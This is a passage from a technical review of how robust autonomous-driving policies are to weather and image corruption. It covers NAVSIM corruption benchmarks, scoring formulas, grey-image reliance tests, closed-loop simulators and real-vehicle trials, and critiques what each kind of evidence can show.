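The first transfer, from control tasks to simulated driving, works in a limited sense. An agent trained in one weather condition can keep nearly all its return in others, and CNSN achieves this with only a modest change to the encoder. But the methods rank differently than they did on control tasks with video backgrounds, where SVEA and SGQN performed well. Both performed poorly in the driving simulator. DBC, whose developers made the most explicit claim about driving, has no published result on this motorway in weather it was not trained in.

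Even the successful CNSN experiment tested only changes in appearance. It kept the map and the task the same, so it did not test whether the agent depended on particular trees or buildings. CNSN's developers suggest that rain may also alter the dynamics, and Yuan and colleagues mention slippery roads. However, CARLA's weather does not change tyre grip, so unless an experimenter lowers the friction separately, the agent that ignores the rain most completely earns the highest score.

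The returns are also hard to interpret as evidence of safety. DrQ-v2's return of −3 in moderate rain could mean that the car pulled away and immediately hit the barrier, or that it stayed in place and made small steering movements. Both are dangerous on a motorway, but they call for different remedies. A high return is ambiguous too, since an agent can earn it by driving fast and crashing late. The traffic adds little difficulty, with 20 other vehicles and no pedestrians.

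A few changes would make experiments in the same simulator far more informative. Experimenters could report collisions per kilometre, with the impact speed and the object struck, and give the result of every training run as well as the mean. They could lower the tyre friction when the road is wet and check whether the agent brakes earlier. They could also place a stopped car beyond visible range in fog and record how fast the agent is travelling when the car first appears.

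## Image-corruption tests of current driving models

Most current driving models learn from recorded road images instead of rendered ones. To test them on poor images, researchers degrade the recordings with software and compare a model's plans for the clean and degraded copies. These tests extend the evidence from simulated to recorded images, although the bad weather in them is usually still synthetic. The best models perform only slightly worse on average when images are degraded, but they can still fail severely in some cases.

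### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption benchmark uses a fixed set of recorded scenes. Software applies one kind of damage at a set strength to every camera image, and the model plans a path from the damaged images. The benchmark then scores the plan against the true positions of the road and other road users. The model runs on both clean and damaged versions of each scene, so differences in traffic or location cannot explain a change in score.

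*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) brought ten families of VLAs into one codebase. Six of them run on NAVSIM, whose test set has 12,146 scenes from 136 recorded drives. The nine image corruptions are blur, dimming to half brightness, motion blur, heavy image compression, sensor noise, fog, rain, snow and overexposure.

For each scene, the model plans the next four seconds. As *S2Planner* (2026) explains, a controller then follows the planned path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. NAVSIM's planning score, known as PDMS, is

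PDMS = 100 · NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. The formula multiplies by both, so either failure normally reduces the whole score to zero. EP is the car's progress as a share of the progress it could safely have made, TTC measures whether the car keeps a large enough time margin before a collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores 91.7.

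The drop for a model f under corruption k is the difference between its clean and corrupted scores:

D_k(f) = PDMS_clean(f) − PDMS_k(f)

A drop in score can result from caution as well as error. The software adds fog to the image but leaves the expected progress at its clear-weather value, so a model that slows down in fog, as a careful driver would, loses points. With an otherwise perfect plan, a model that halves its progress scores 79, and one that doesn't move scores 58.

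### Clean scores and rankings under corruption

The table lists scores from Fu and colleagues for released models and for their own model, DriveBase+. Every model except OneVL had a reinforcement-learning stage in its training.

| Model | Clean | Blur | Dimming | Fog | Snow | Mean drop, blur and dimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 90.88 | 91.03 | 89.33 | 86.02 | 0.31 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.71 | 87.34 | 90.18 | 88.21 | 84.94 | 1.94 |
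| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 88.21 | 89.91 | 89.01 | 88.72 | 1.44 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 88.22 | 87.98 | 82.57 | 78.28 | 2.25 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 84.20 | 80.41 | 59.22 | 56.87 | 7.18 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 86.98 | 88.18 | 86.19 | 86.13 | 1.35 |
| NoRD | 85.80 | 83.77 | 84.10 | 79.87 | 79.99 | 1.87 |

ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive, WAM-Flow and AutoVLA score within 1.3 points of one another on clean images, but in snow the best and worst of them are 32 points apart. Fu and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings of eleven models on clean and corrupted images. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. In snow, 38 of the 55 pairs of models kept their clean order and 17 reversed it, so tau was (38 − 17)/55 = 0.38. Under sensor noise, it was 0.85. A model's clean score therefore gives some indication of its rank under sensor noise, but little indication of its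 rank in snow.

AutoVLA had the largest performance losses. It takes twelve images as input, four from each of three cameras, while ReCogDrive takes one. The extra images did not make AutoVLA more robust here because Fu and colleagues corrupted all of them.

Different patterns of failure can produce the same drop in the mean score. A two-point drop could mean that every plan became slightly worse, or that about 270 of the 12,146 plans went from a score of 90 to zero. Small differences between plans can also change the score sharply. In one scene, DriveBase+ produced six plans that differed by less than half a metre. Two scored about 87, and the other four scored zero for leaving the drivable area.

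Some papers exploit this variation by generating several plans and reporting the one that scores best against the true scene data. Fu and colleagues found that doing this with six plans per scene adds 0.90 to 1.34 points for most of the models they tested, more than the 0.83 points separating the five best earlier models. A car could not choose its plans this way because it has no access to the true scene data.

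### What augmentation protects against

Fu and colleagues next tested data augmentation, using the planner from ReCogDrive-2B. They trained one version by imitation on clean recordings, and another on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images. Blur and dimming lowered the first version's score by an average of 2.20 points and the second's by 0.38, while their scores on clean images were nearly the same.

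The test used the same blur and dimming as the second version's training, so it was not zero-shot. Under the corruptions left out of training (motion blur, compression and noise), augmentation reduced the average drop by 0.61 points in the one training run analysed. Nearly all of that reduction came from motion blur, which resembles the blur in the training images. After both versions had undergone reinforcement learning, the average drop under fog, rain, snow and overexposure was 2.41 points with augmentation and 2.61 without. As in the control tasks, augmentation helped mainly with the changes it was designed to imitate.

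DriveBase+ uses a larger image-and-text model and trains part of it on the augmented images, instead of training only the planner on fixed features. It lost an average of 0.60 points under the three held-out corruptions, compared with 1.07 for the smaller model. Training the image-and-text model on clean images alone increased the losses from stronger blur and dimming, so the encoder itself apparently needs to be trained on degraded images. But DriveBase+ still lost more than five points in snow, about as much as the smaller model, and finished behind Qwen-Drive and OneVL.

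### Reinforcement learning and robustness

Most of these models had post-training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the scheme described earlier that favours plans scoring above their group's average. With r_i as the reward of plan i, μ as the mean reward of its group (eight plans in these experiments) and σ as the group's standard deviation, GRPO weights the plan by its advantage:

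A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

If six plans score 90 and two score zero, the six each get an advantage of about 0.58 and the two each get about −1.73. Another term keeps the policy close to a reference policy trained by imitation. Standard GRPO uses only clean images, so the model never learns from plans that go wrong because an image is blurred.

The next table compares models before and after reinforcement learning.

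| Model | Clean score | Drop, blur and dimming | Drop, motion blur, compression and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B, released | 86.36 → 90.71 | 2.02 → 1.94 | 1.90 → 1.95 |
| Qwen-Drive, released | 87.95 → 90.50 | 2.49 → 1.44 | 3.39 → 2.18 |
| NoRD, released | 76.57 → 85.80 | 1.27 → 1.87 | 0.30 → 0.77 |
| ReCogDrive-2B planner with augmentation | 86.82 → 91.05 | 0.38 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 1.07 |

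Scores on clean images all rose, but robustness improved in Qwen-Drive, worsened in NoRD and stayed about the same in the released ReCogDrive. In the augmented model, GRPO increased the score drop under blur and dimming by 0.46 points. In Fu and colleagues' breakdown of the extra loss under blur, shorter times to collision accounted for 0.58 points and at-fault collisions for 0.28, while greater progress offset 0.29 points. The policy kept moving forward on blurred images by leaving a smaller safety margin.

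GRPO raised the augmented model's score on blurred images from 86.29 to 89.65, a smaller gain than on clean images. The training reward may partly explain the difference, because it gives progress a weight of 10, twice its weight in PDMS. On a separate set of scenes, halving that weight raised the average score over clean and corrupted images by 0.27 points, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

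Fu and colleagues conclude that a model should learn robustness before reinforcement learning. The results of simply mixing corrupted images into GRPO support this conclusion. The mixing helped a model that had trained only on clean images, but on the development scenes it more than doubled the score drop of the model trained with augmentation. Another variant also trained the model to reproduce, from a corrupted image, the best plan it had found from the clean one. This reduced the drop under blur and dimming to 0.19 points for both starting models, but lowered the clean-image score of the one without augmentation by about half a point. A model can therefore also learn robustness during reinforcement learning, if it is trained there on which plan to produce from a corrupted image.

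GRPO also reduced the agreement between consecutive plans, which the reward doesn't include. The second version of NAVSIM measures this agreement. ReCogDrive-2B's score fell from 86 to 28 after reinforcement learning, and Qwen-Drive's fell from 64 to 20, while NoRD's fell by less than two points. A car that followed inconsistent plans would steer and brake unevenly, but PDMS doesn't capture this because the test scores one plan at a time.

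### The grey-image test

A model that ignores its cameras will have a small drop under any corruption. To check for this, Fu and colleagues replaced every image with uniform grey and measured the loss, which they call visual reliance:

R = PDMS_clean − PDMS_grey

Before reinforcement learning, NoRD lost 0.30 points under motion blur, compression and noise, the smallest drop in the comparison. It also lost only 18.6 points on grey images, while AutoVLA and the smaller DriveBase model lost between 43 and 50, so its apparent robustness came at least partly from using the camera less. Reinforcement learning raised NoRD's visual reliance by 17.7 points, and its drops under corruption grew too. Fu and colleagues compared seven pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. Visual reliance rose in all seven, and the models whose reliance rose most also tended to have the largest increases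 in drop. A larger drop after training can therefore be a side effect of the model making more use of the camera, which is desirable.

DriveBase+ still scored 53 with no visual information. The model also receives the car's speed and a navigation command, and on a clear, straight road it can do well by continuing as before. When Fu and colleagues removed the car's motion data from a planner's input, its score on clean images fell by 0.63 points and the drop caused by blur grew by 0.61 points. The planner evidently used motion data to compensate for poor images, but this fails when something unexpected appears ahead.

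*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) includes a similar test on nuScenes, another set of recorded drives. With blank images, the average distance between the planned and human paths grew from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.09% to 1.83%. This twentyfold increase in collisions shows that the model used its cameras, but about 98% of the plans made from blank images were still collision-free. Most short stretches of recorded driving can be planned with very little camera input, so an average over them gives little weight to the moments when the cameras matter.

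The grey-image test is also ambiguous. Training includes no uniformly grey images, so a model may react erratically to them for reasons unrelated to how it uses good images. A model that sensibly stopped when its cameras failed would make no progress and lose more than 30 points. It would appear heavily dependent on vision, and the test could not distinguish it from a model that drove off the road.

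### Covering the hazard

Corrupting a whole image lowers image quality and may also hide the one road user who matters. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) separated these effects in 691 nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path. The study placed simulated glare or lens dirt of equal strength either over the hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image.

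Covering the hazard changed the plans, but equal damage elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. When the hazard was covered, AutoVLA and a second VLA, Impromptu-VLA, kept their speed or increased it, and AutoVLA had more collisions. In one scene with a pedestrian 11.6 metres ahead, every type of degradation led to a plan that travelled further than the plan from the clean image. Qwen-Drive slowed down instead. AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA seem to treat an obscured patch of road as empty. A policy trained to behave the same way whether or not its view is obscured would be expected to fail like this.

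These results conflict with the NAVSIM scores on fog. Qwen-Drive lost only 1.5 points in fog on NAVSIM, but Guo and Song found that fog raised its collision rate. The two studies used different recordings and may have used different fog strengths. The choice of scenes probably matters too, because Guo and Song kept only those with someone in the way, while the NAVSIM average also includes scenes where fog hides nothing important.

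Sudden image damage did little harm if the model's earlier frames were clean. Guo and Song used this to design a simple repair that fills in a damaged region from the last clean image, or replaces the whole frame if the damage is extensive. The repair reduced collisions under the conditions that had harmed each model. However, when the damage persisted, the replacement image was two seconds old, so it would not show a child who had stepped off the kerb since then.

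Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested models built on image-and-text networks against two older planners, UniAD and VAD. Under most of the six sensor corruptions, the newer models were more robust, though Liao and colleagues still judged them inadequate. The benchmark compares each model's error on corrupted inputs with its own clean error:

MCL2 = (average error, corrupted / average error, clean) · (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

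The second factor penalises models that fail to produce a usable path. Without it, the average would omit those failures. But the penalty is mild. Producing no path in one case out of ten would raise a model's figure by only 10%, although a car without a plan needs an immediate fallback. The ratio also makes models with large clean errors look better, because the same added error is a smaller proportion of the clean error.

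### Synthetic and recorded weather

A common way to add fog mixes the clear colour J of each pixel with the colour of the fog A:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, an object 20 metres away keeps 55% of its own colour, and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. The result depends on accurate distances. Guo and Song estimated them from a pixel's height in the image, as if everything lay on flat ground. The top of a nearby lorry is high in the image, so this method overestimates its distance and adds more fog there than at the wheels.

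Even with accurate distances, the recording still shows a clear day. The road has no reflections, pedestrians carry no umbrellas, and other drivers keep the speeds and gaps they use in fair weather.

*FALCON* (2026) reports results for both recorded conditions and artificially corrupted images. Its network uses camera images to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, and by what. The score, out of 100, measures the overlap between predicted and true volumes.

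| Condition | Source of the images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Recorded | 30.3 |
| Rain | Recorded | 29.8 |
| Night | Recorded | 16.8 |
| Undamaged comparison set | Recorded | 28.9 |
| Exposure halved | Software | 25.2 |
| Sensor noise | Software | 18.2 |
| Mildest blur | Software | 13.8 |

Rain recorded on the road had almost no effect on the score, while night reduced it by 45%. Halving the exposure in software reduced it by only 13%. Darkening an image preserves most of its detail, whereas a camera at night collects too little light to record that detail. The small losses that most VLAs showed under dimming are therefore poor evidence that they can drive at night. Even the mildest artificial blur was far more damaging than recorded rain, so a model that does badly on synthetic corruptions won't always do badly in real weather.

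The recorded conditions in *FALCON* also differ in traffic and location, and its rain may have been light. Recordings of bad weather have no clean copy of the same moment, so the effect of the weather is hard to isolate. *S2R-Bench* compares recordings from varied weather, light and road conditions with simulated data, but it tests perception, not planning. A more useful test for driving models would use repeated recordings of the same route, in dry and wet weather and by day and night, and compare moments with similar traffic.

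Guo and Song added artificial glare and dirt to nuScenes scenes recorded at night or in rain. Covering the hazard had the same effect as in daylight, and at night it raised the collision rate of both planners they tested.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) was designed to control image corruption precisely. It applies 12 corruptions at five strengths to ten video clips of about four seconds each, producing 600 corrupted clips. A baseline network that estimates camera health from the images achieved a correlation of only 0.34 with the correct values. Those values come from the software's settings, so they don't measure whether a driver or a model could still see the road. Aher tested no planner, and ten clips from two days in Michigan cannot represent the range of roads a car would meet.

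### Closed-loop tests

*DriveDegrade*, the source of some of Fu and colleagues' corruptions, measures how much degradation camera-only planners tolerate. Scoring one plan cannot show whether a car recovers from a mistake. Bench2Drive-Robust, the closed-loop counterpart of DriveDegrade, interrupts the camera stream, adds errors to the car's readings of its own motion and delays its controls. Both benchmarks test finished models, so they can reveal a weakness but cannot show which stage of training caused it.

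*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) also includes a closed-loop test on ten Bench2Drive routes with severe sensor noise. Five models kept adapting during the test, without labels, and all five drove better than they did without adaptation. The comparison somewhat favors adaptation, because where several configurations were available, the paper reports the one that scored best on those routes. In separate tests on recordings, adaptation increased the error in some scenes, which is a serious problem for a car that changes its own policy on the road.

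Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested small driving policies in VISTA, a closed-loop simulator built from recorded driving. They varied the setting, season, weather, time of day and traffic, separately or in combinations of up to three. Policies based on vision transformers were markedly more robust than similar-sized networks of older designs. The NAVSIM snow results also support the point in the paper's title, that no single figure describes a model's robustness.

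*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) changes the scene instead of the image quality. It uses 100 pairs of routes in CARLA with the same location and traffic, but one route in each pair contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a construction cone in a neighbouring lane. Across seven models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the unfamiliar routes. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models, including one with a lidar that could measure the distance to the wall, went from nearly perfect scores to zero.

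SimLingo, which is built on a large image-and-text model, lost 30.6% of its successes in this test, while HiP-AD, a camera-based model without one, lost 19.8%. Liao and colleagues found an advantage for large image-and-text models, but the tests require different abilities. Broad pretraining may help a model recognise a familiar car through noise without helping it decide what to do when lorries block the whole road.

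PlanT 2.0 lost even more of its successes, 31.8%, although it uses no camera. It receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, so distracting images can't have caused its failures. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that it had learned to respond to the particular sizes and positions of obstacles in its training data. A perfectly background-invariant encoder would not correct this, since the weakness is in the planner. A rule-based program with the same information lost only 1.8%, so nearly all the routes were solvable.

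Scores have risen quickly since then. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a system that monitors a driving model and assigns it tasks. The system raised one model's overall driving score on Fail2Drive from 74.8 to 87.4, and reached 90.3 with another model. Its developers had extended it for Fail2Drive's unusual conditions, so those conditions were not wholly new to it. On routes they had held out, the score still rose from 79.5 to 91.8. These results are good evidence that developers can fix known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence about failures that no benchmark yet includes.

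### From single plans to continuous driving

These tests on recorded images cover augmentation and broad pretraining. Augmentation works well for the corruptions in the training data and very similar ones, but it has done little for snow. None of the tests includes DBC, VIBES or CNSN, which researchers developed for control tasks and simulated motorways, so it is still unknown whether those methods work on recorded images.

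NAVSIM's limits also make a small drop in score weaker evidence of robustness. It scores each plan once and then moves to another scene, so a slight drift in fog cannot build up as it could on a road. Other road users cannot respond to the car, so a pedestrian does not hesitate when it fails to slow down, and a driver behind does not brake when it stops without reason.

Models trained on NAVSIM perform much worse when they must drive continuously among reacting traffic. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested three such planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from images. The best planner scored 91.9 on the second version of NAVSIM, but in HUGSIM it completed only 43% of the route on average and 78% in the easiest scenarios. HUGSIM's scenarios are deliberately difficult and its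 rendered images differ from the originals, so reacting traffic only partly explains the weaker results. The same study found that training a planner's image features to resemble those of a large pretrained vision network improved results on both benchmarks. Using features from an untrained network instead lowered the NAVSIM score, so the benefit came from what the pretrained network had learned. This supports starting from a general encoder, although the tests did not add bad weather.

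High NAVSIM scores help choose which models deserve further testing. A collapse like AutoVLA's in snow is a good reason to reject a model for snowy roads, but a small drop is not enough to accept one, because the tests leave out computing time and the effects of a moving vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues included those effects by corrupting the live camera feed of a real car. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), the candidate with the highest NAVSIM score took a median of 1.5 seconds to turn camera images into a plan on board a real car, missing the 1.2-second deadline. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds.

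## Experiments on real vehicles

In a moving car, a steering error changes the next image, and the network's response may correct the error or add to it. The most direct evidence comes from Lambertenghi and colleagues, who tested a camera network trained by imitation, applying the same corruptions to recordings and to a car on a public street. Policies trained by reinforcement learning have also driven real vehicles, mostly at low speed on short routes.

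### A Passat on a 450-metre street

The test car, a Volkswagen Passat, carried five cameras and three lidars. It drove at a fixed 20 km/h along a street with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly blocked the right-hand lane. The researchers tested two driving systems. The first was a network that turned each camera image directly into a steering angle. It learned from 292,000 images from 150 recorded drives, each paired with a steering command. The crop described earlier removed nearly half of every frame, including the sky, so the engineers had already taken out much of the background by hand. The second system was a modular stack that detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

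The 72 corruptions, 41 for images and 31 for lidar data, went through three tests:

1. **Offline:** software corrupted a 128-second recording, and the researchers compared each system's outputs with those for the clean recording.
2. **On the car's hardware:** the car's computers replayed recorded data and corrupted it as it arrived. Each image corruption had to take less than 33 milliseconds, the time between frames, and each lidar corruption less than 200.
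3. **On the road:** software corrupted the live sensor data as the car drove. The researchers started at the highest severity and tried a milder one only after a failure.

The hardware test ruled out five image corruptions as too slow, including fog, which took 288 milliseconds per image, and falling rain, which took 40. The road tests therefore did not measure how the camera network handles fog or falling rain, although both matter more to drivers than most of the corruptions that remained.

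### Offline errors and real drives

The offline error is the average squared difference between the steering-wheel angles for clean and corrupted images, in squared radians. The table lists some of the clearest mismatches.

| Image corruption | Error averaged over severities | Error at the worst severity | Drive at full severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 1.88 | Completed |
| Histogram equalisation (redistributed brightness) | 0.65 | 1.30 | Completed |
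| Edge outlines | 0.65 | 0.81 | Completed |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 0.73 | Oversteered |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.23 | 0.50 | Oversteered |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 0.39 | Oversteered after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter (keeps fine detail only) | 0.10 | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |

The raindrop corruption at its highest severity typically changed the steering-wheel angle by 79 degrees, and the car still finished, but the high-pass filter changed the angle by about 18 degrees and the car had a collision.

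One likely reason is that errors in alternating directions largely cancel, because the car has little time to respond to each. Histogram equalisation produced the most steering jitter of any corruption, yet the car completed the route. A smaller error that is always in the same direction accumulates. For example, if the steering wheel stays 18 degrees off centre and the front wheels turn by a fifteenth of that, a car with axles 2.8 metres apart would move about three metres sideways in five seconds at 20 km/h.

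Failures clustered at a few points along the street, including one where the car came out of a bend and drifted into parked cars. The location of an error therefore also matters, but averaging the error over a whole recording gives those few seconds no extra weight.

Offline error was still somewhat informative, since its rank correlation with the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But none of the five settings with the largest offline errors was among the five that Lambertenghi and colleagues ranked as most likely to fail on the road. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the results give one outcome per severity, so many settings tie at a failure rate of 100% and the choice of five among them is partly arbitrary. A repeat drive could also change individual entries in the table, especially the collision that came 4% before the end.

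The lidar system had the same problem, although its planner receives a list of obstacles instead of an image. Impulse noise left 96% of its detections intact, but the car failed at all three severities. One method of randomly thinning the lidar data removed about a quarter of the detections, yet the car completed the route. The researchers saw nearby vehicles briefly vanish from the obstacle list and reappear, which could keep the planner from settling on a path even with the background already removed.

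### Training on artificial corruptions and driving in real mud

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial corruptions can prepare a network for real ones. They made one corrupted copy of every training image, picking the type and severity at random, and trained the steering network further on both the clean and corrupted images. The original and retrained networks then each drove the full street three times in five conditions, which included real mud, water and sunlight.

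| Condition | Original network, completed runs | Retrained network, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In glare, every run with the original network ended in a collision, two of them within the first 14% of the route. The retrained network also drove slightly better in normal conditions, averaging 1.02 metres from the reference path, compared with 1.18 metres for the original.

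The difference between twelve completed runs out of twelve in difficult conditions and one out of twelve is too large to attribute to chance, but the corruptions may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not test a network given the same amount of extra training on clean images alone, and the improvement in normal conditions suggests that the extra training itself may have helped. Twelve runs are also too few to establish a low failure rate, because a network that failed 22% of the time would still complete twelve in a row about one time in twenty.

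The result is more encouraging than the augmentation experiments on NAVSIM, where training on blurred and dimmed images did little to help in snow. The difference is probably due to the wider range of corruptions used here, which included artificial raindrops and glare. The network had therefore trained on artificial versions of the real conditions, and on the same street. Most of these versions were fairly crude, so they did not have to match the real conditions closely.

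Driving at a fixed speed limits what the experiment can show about safety. A careful driver dazzled by the sun would slow down, but this network controls only the steering, so it could succeed only by holding its usual course. Grip hardly mattered, because full braking from 20 km/h takes 2.2 metres on a dry road and 3.9 metres on a wet one, using the earlier friction values. The wet-road runs therefore mainly tested how the network handled reflections.

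### Early reinforcement-learned policies on real cars

In an early experiment, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the agent got the most reward by driving as far as possible without help. The best agent that learned directly from pixels trained for 35 episodes over 37 minutes and needed one takeover in its test. The best agent with a compressed image representation trained for 11 episodes over 15 minutes and needed none.

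The compression came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct the image from them. It therefore has to record the hedges and the sky, which a background-invariant encoder would ignore. The autoencoder probably worked because the agent trained and drove on one short road whose scenery barely changed. Kendall and colleagues expected that harder tasks would need more than this kind of compression, and suggested that the reward should help determine what the representation keeps. DBC took that approach two years later, but only in simulation.

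When an agent learns on the road, a safety driver must be able to catch its mistakes. Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, therefore trained steering policies in the CARLA simulator, typically on the equivalent of about 115 days of driving. They then tested ten models in a full-size car, in more than 400 drives on nine routes at 15 to 30 km/h, and measured the share of the distance each one drove without human intervention.

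The policies received a small camera image together with a segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, road marking or anything else. During training, the researchers varied the simulated weather and the rendering quality, and altered the images with noise, blur and changes in brightness. One model, trained with a single weather setting, low-quality rendering and no altered images, performed worst of the ten on the road. Another received only the segmentation and did almost as well as the standard model, so removing colour and texture made little difference. These results agree with the simulated experiments on the value of varied training images. But they come from noisy tests with one to four trained models of each type, and simulation scores poorly predicted which of the better policies would do well on the road.

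Two of the failures were unrelated to distractors. The first CARLA maps had only double road lines, and policies trained on them did not respond to single lines in real footage. In the other case, the car earned reward for following straight paths between checkpoints, and one of those paths crossed a kerb. The real car drove over the kerb as well. A better encoder would not have corrected this, because the mistake came from the reward and the policy had transferred successfully.

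The simulated roads had no moving cars or pedestrians, so Osiński and colleagues relied on the safety driver to deal with traffic. Their results cover only road following, which is also all the Twizy learned.

### Replacing the camera image with a map

A more recent approach gives the policy no raw images. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained policies in CARLA and used them to drive a full-size electric van, a Ford E-Transit, without further training on real data. An existing segmentation network labels every pixel from the front camera as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. Software then projects the labels onto the ground, assumed to be flat, to produce an overhead map of the surrounding 20 by 20 metres. The policy receives this map, the planned route and the van's motion. It outputs a path curvature and a target speed, which a controller tuned for the van converts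 into steering and throttle.

The policy first trains for a million steps on the simulator's perfect maps. It then trains for another half a million steps on maps that the software makes from simulated camera images. These maps contain some of the gaps and distortions that the policy will encounter on the road.

If the labels are correct, the policy receives no information about shadows, paint colours or building styles. But the engineers decide what counts as background when they choose the map's 14 categories. A wet road and a dry road are both labelled "road", so the policy cannot distinguish them, even if its reward depends on braking distance.

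Huang and colleagues bound how much performance the policy can lose when it moves from the simulator to the van:

real return ≥ simulated return − C₁·ε_seg − C₂·ε_pid − C₃·δ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_seg is the segmentation error, ε_pid is the controller's error in following the requested motion, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The bound δ limits the total variation distance between the maps from the second training stage and the maps on the real van. This distance is zero when the two sets of maps have the same distribution and one when their distributions do not overlap.

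The last term makes this guarantee demanding. In the supporting theorem, it equals 2·R_max·δ/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward per step. With R_max = 1 and the discount factor used in training, γ = 0.98, the term is 5,000·δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 50, which the term reaches at δ = 0.01, so the guarantee is vacuous from that point on. Each map has more than half a million cells, and a classifier could probably tell real maps from simulated ones far more reliably than a δ of 0.01 allows. The bound identifies which errors matter, but, as with the bisimulation bounds, the evidence for the system has to come from tests.

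The maps were poor. In 200 simulated scenes, they marked 51% of the area as road, when only 31% was road. Their overlap with the true maps, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 for road and below 0.01 for vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings. On simulated test routes, the success rate of the main policy, DriveVLM-RL, fell from 57% with perfect maps and direct control to 27% with the complete system. In towns absent from training, success rates were between 0 and 10%, with or without the new maps. Removing differences in appearance did not enable the policy to handle unfamiliar road layouts.

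The van's tests were much easier. They took place in Madison, Wisconsin, on a single day in December 2025, with speed limited to 15 km/h. Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials of each policy in three situations:

| Situation | DriveVLM-RL, successful trials | VLM-RL, successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 18 | 14 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop sign, in some trials with a pedestrian | 15 | 2 |

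Both policies used the same maps and controller but were trained with different rewards. VLM-RL's reward compared each simulated scene with fixed descriptions of a clear road and a collision, while DriveVLM-RL's also penalised specific hazards, such as a person crossing. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference, which is plausible, but they trained only one transferable policy with each reward, so part of the gap could be due to chance in training.

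It is also unclear how much the policy contributed to the van's slowing and stopping. In a replay of recorded images from the stop-sign tests, DriveVLM-RL's requested speed averaged 32.4 km/h when the road was clear and 30.0 km/h when a hazard detector had identified the pedestrian. Both speeds are above the van's limit, so this reduction alone would not have slowed it. Huang and colleagues present the replay only as a check that the policy responds, and the van drove much more slowly in the live trials. The published pseudocode also contains an emergency brake for obstacles within a set distance, which may account for some of the stops. Both policies had the same safety layer, so it does not explain the difference between them.

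Other researchers have concentrated on the vehicle's motion. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning that drove a real vehicle without further training. The system kept the real vehicle aligned with a virtual one, which the paper argues makes the agent robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather. This can hold only while the tyres have enough grip for the real vehicle to follow the virtual one. If the virtual vehicle brakes as if the road were dry, no controller can make a real vehicle on ice do the same. The paper leaves higher speeds and harder conditions to future work.

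### Translated images and a copied corridor

Software can also redraw the image in the style of the simulator instead of reducing it to a map. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (Samak, Samak and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from a noisy picture and removes the noise in steps. The model takes each real frame and a sample picture from the simulator, and produces an image with the layout of the real frame and the look of the simulator. The driving policy, which learned by imitation in simulation, receives only the redrawn image.

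The experiments used a small model car indoors and a larger wheeled robot outdoors, but no full-size car. On a straight pavement, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials with the new method, seven with CycleGAN, an older method of image translation, and six with a policy trained on randomly varied simulated images. With ten trials each, these differences could be due to chance. The new method needed about ten simulator images to adapt the generator, whereas the policy with random variation trained on 192,000.

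Redrawing is slow and can change the content of the scene. On the robot's computer, the method ran at about six updates per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.4 metres between updates. When Samak and colleagues used too many denoising steps with one generator, it added a basketball, a hoop and players to the picture. Such a generator might also erase a pedestrian, particularly if the simulator images it imitates contain none. The semantic map can lose a pedestrian too, but engineers can compare its labels with the camera image more easily than they can check every detail of a redrawn scene.

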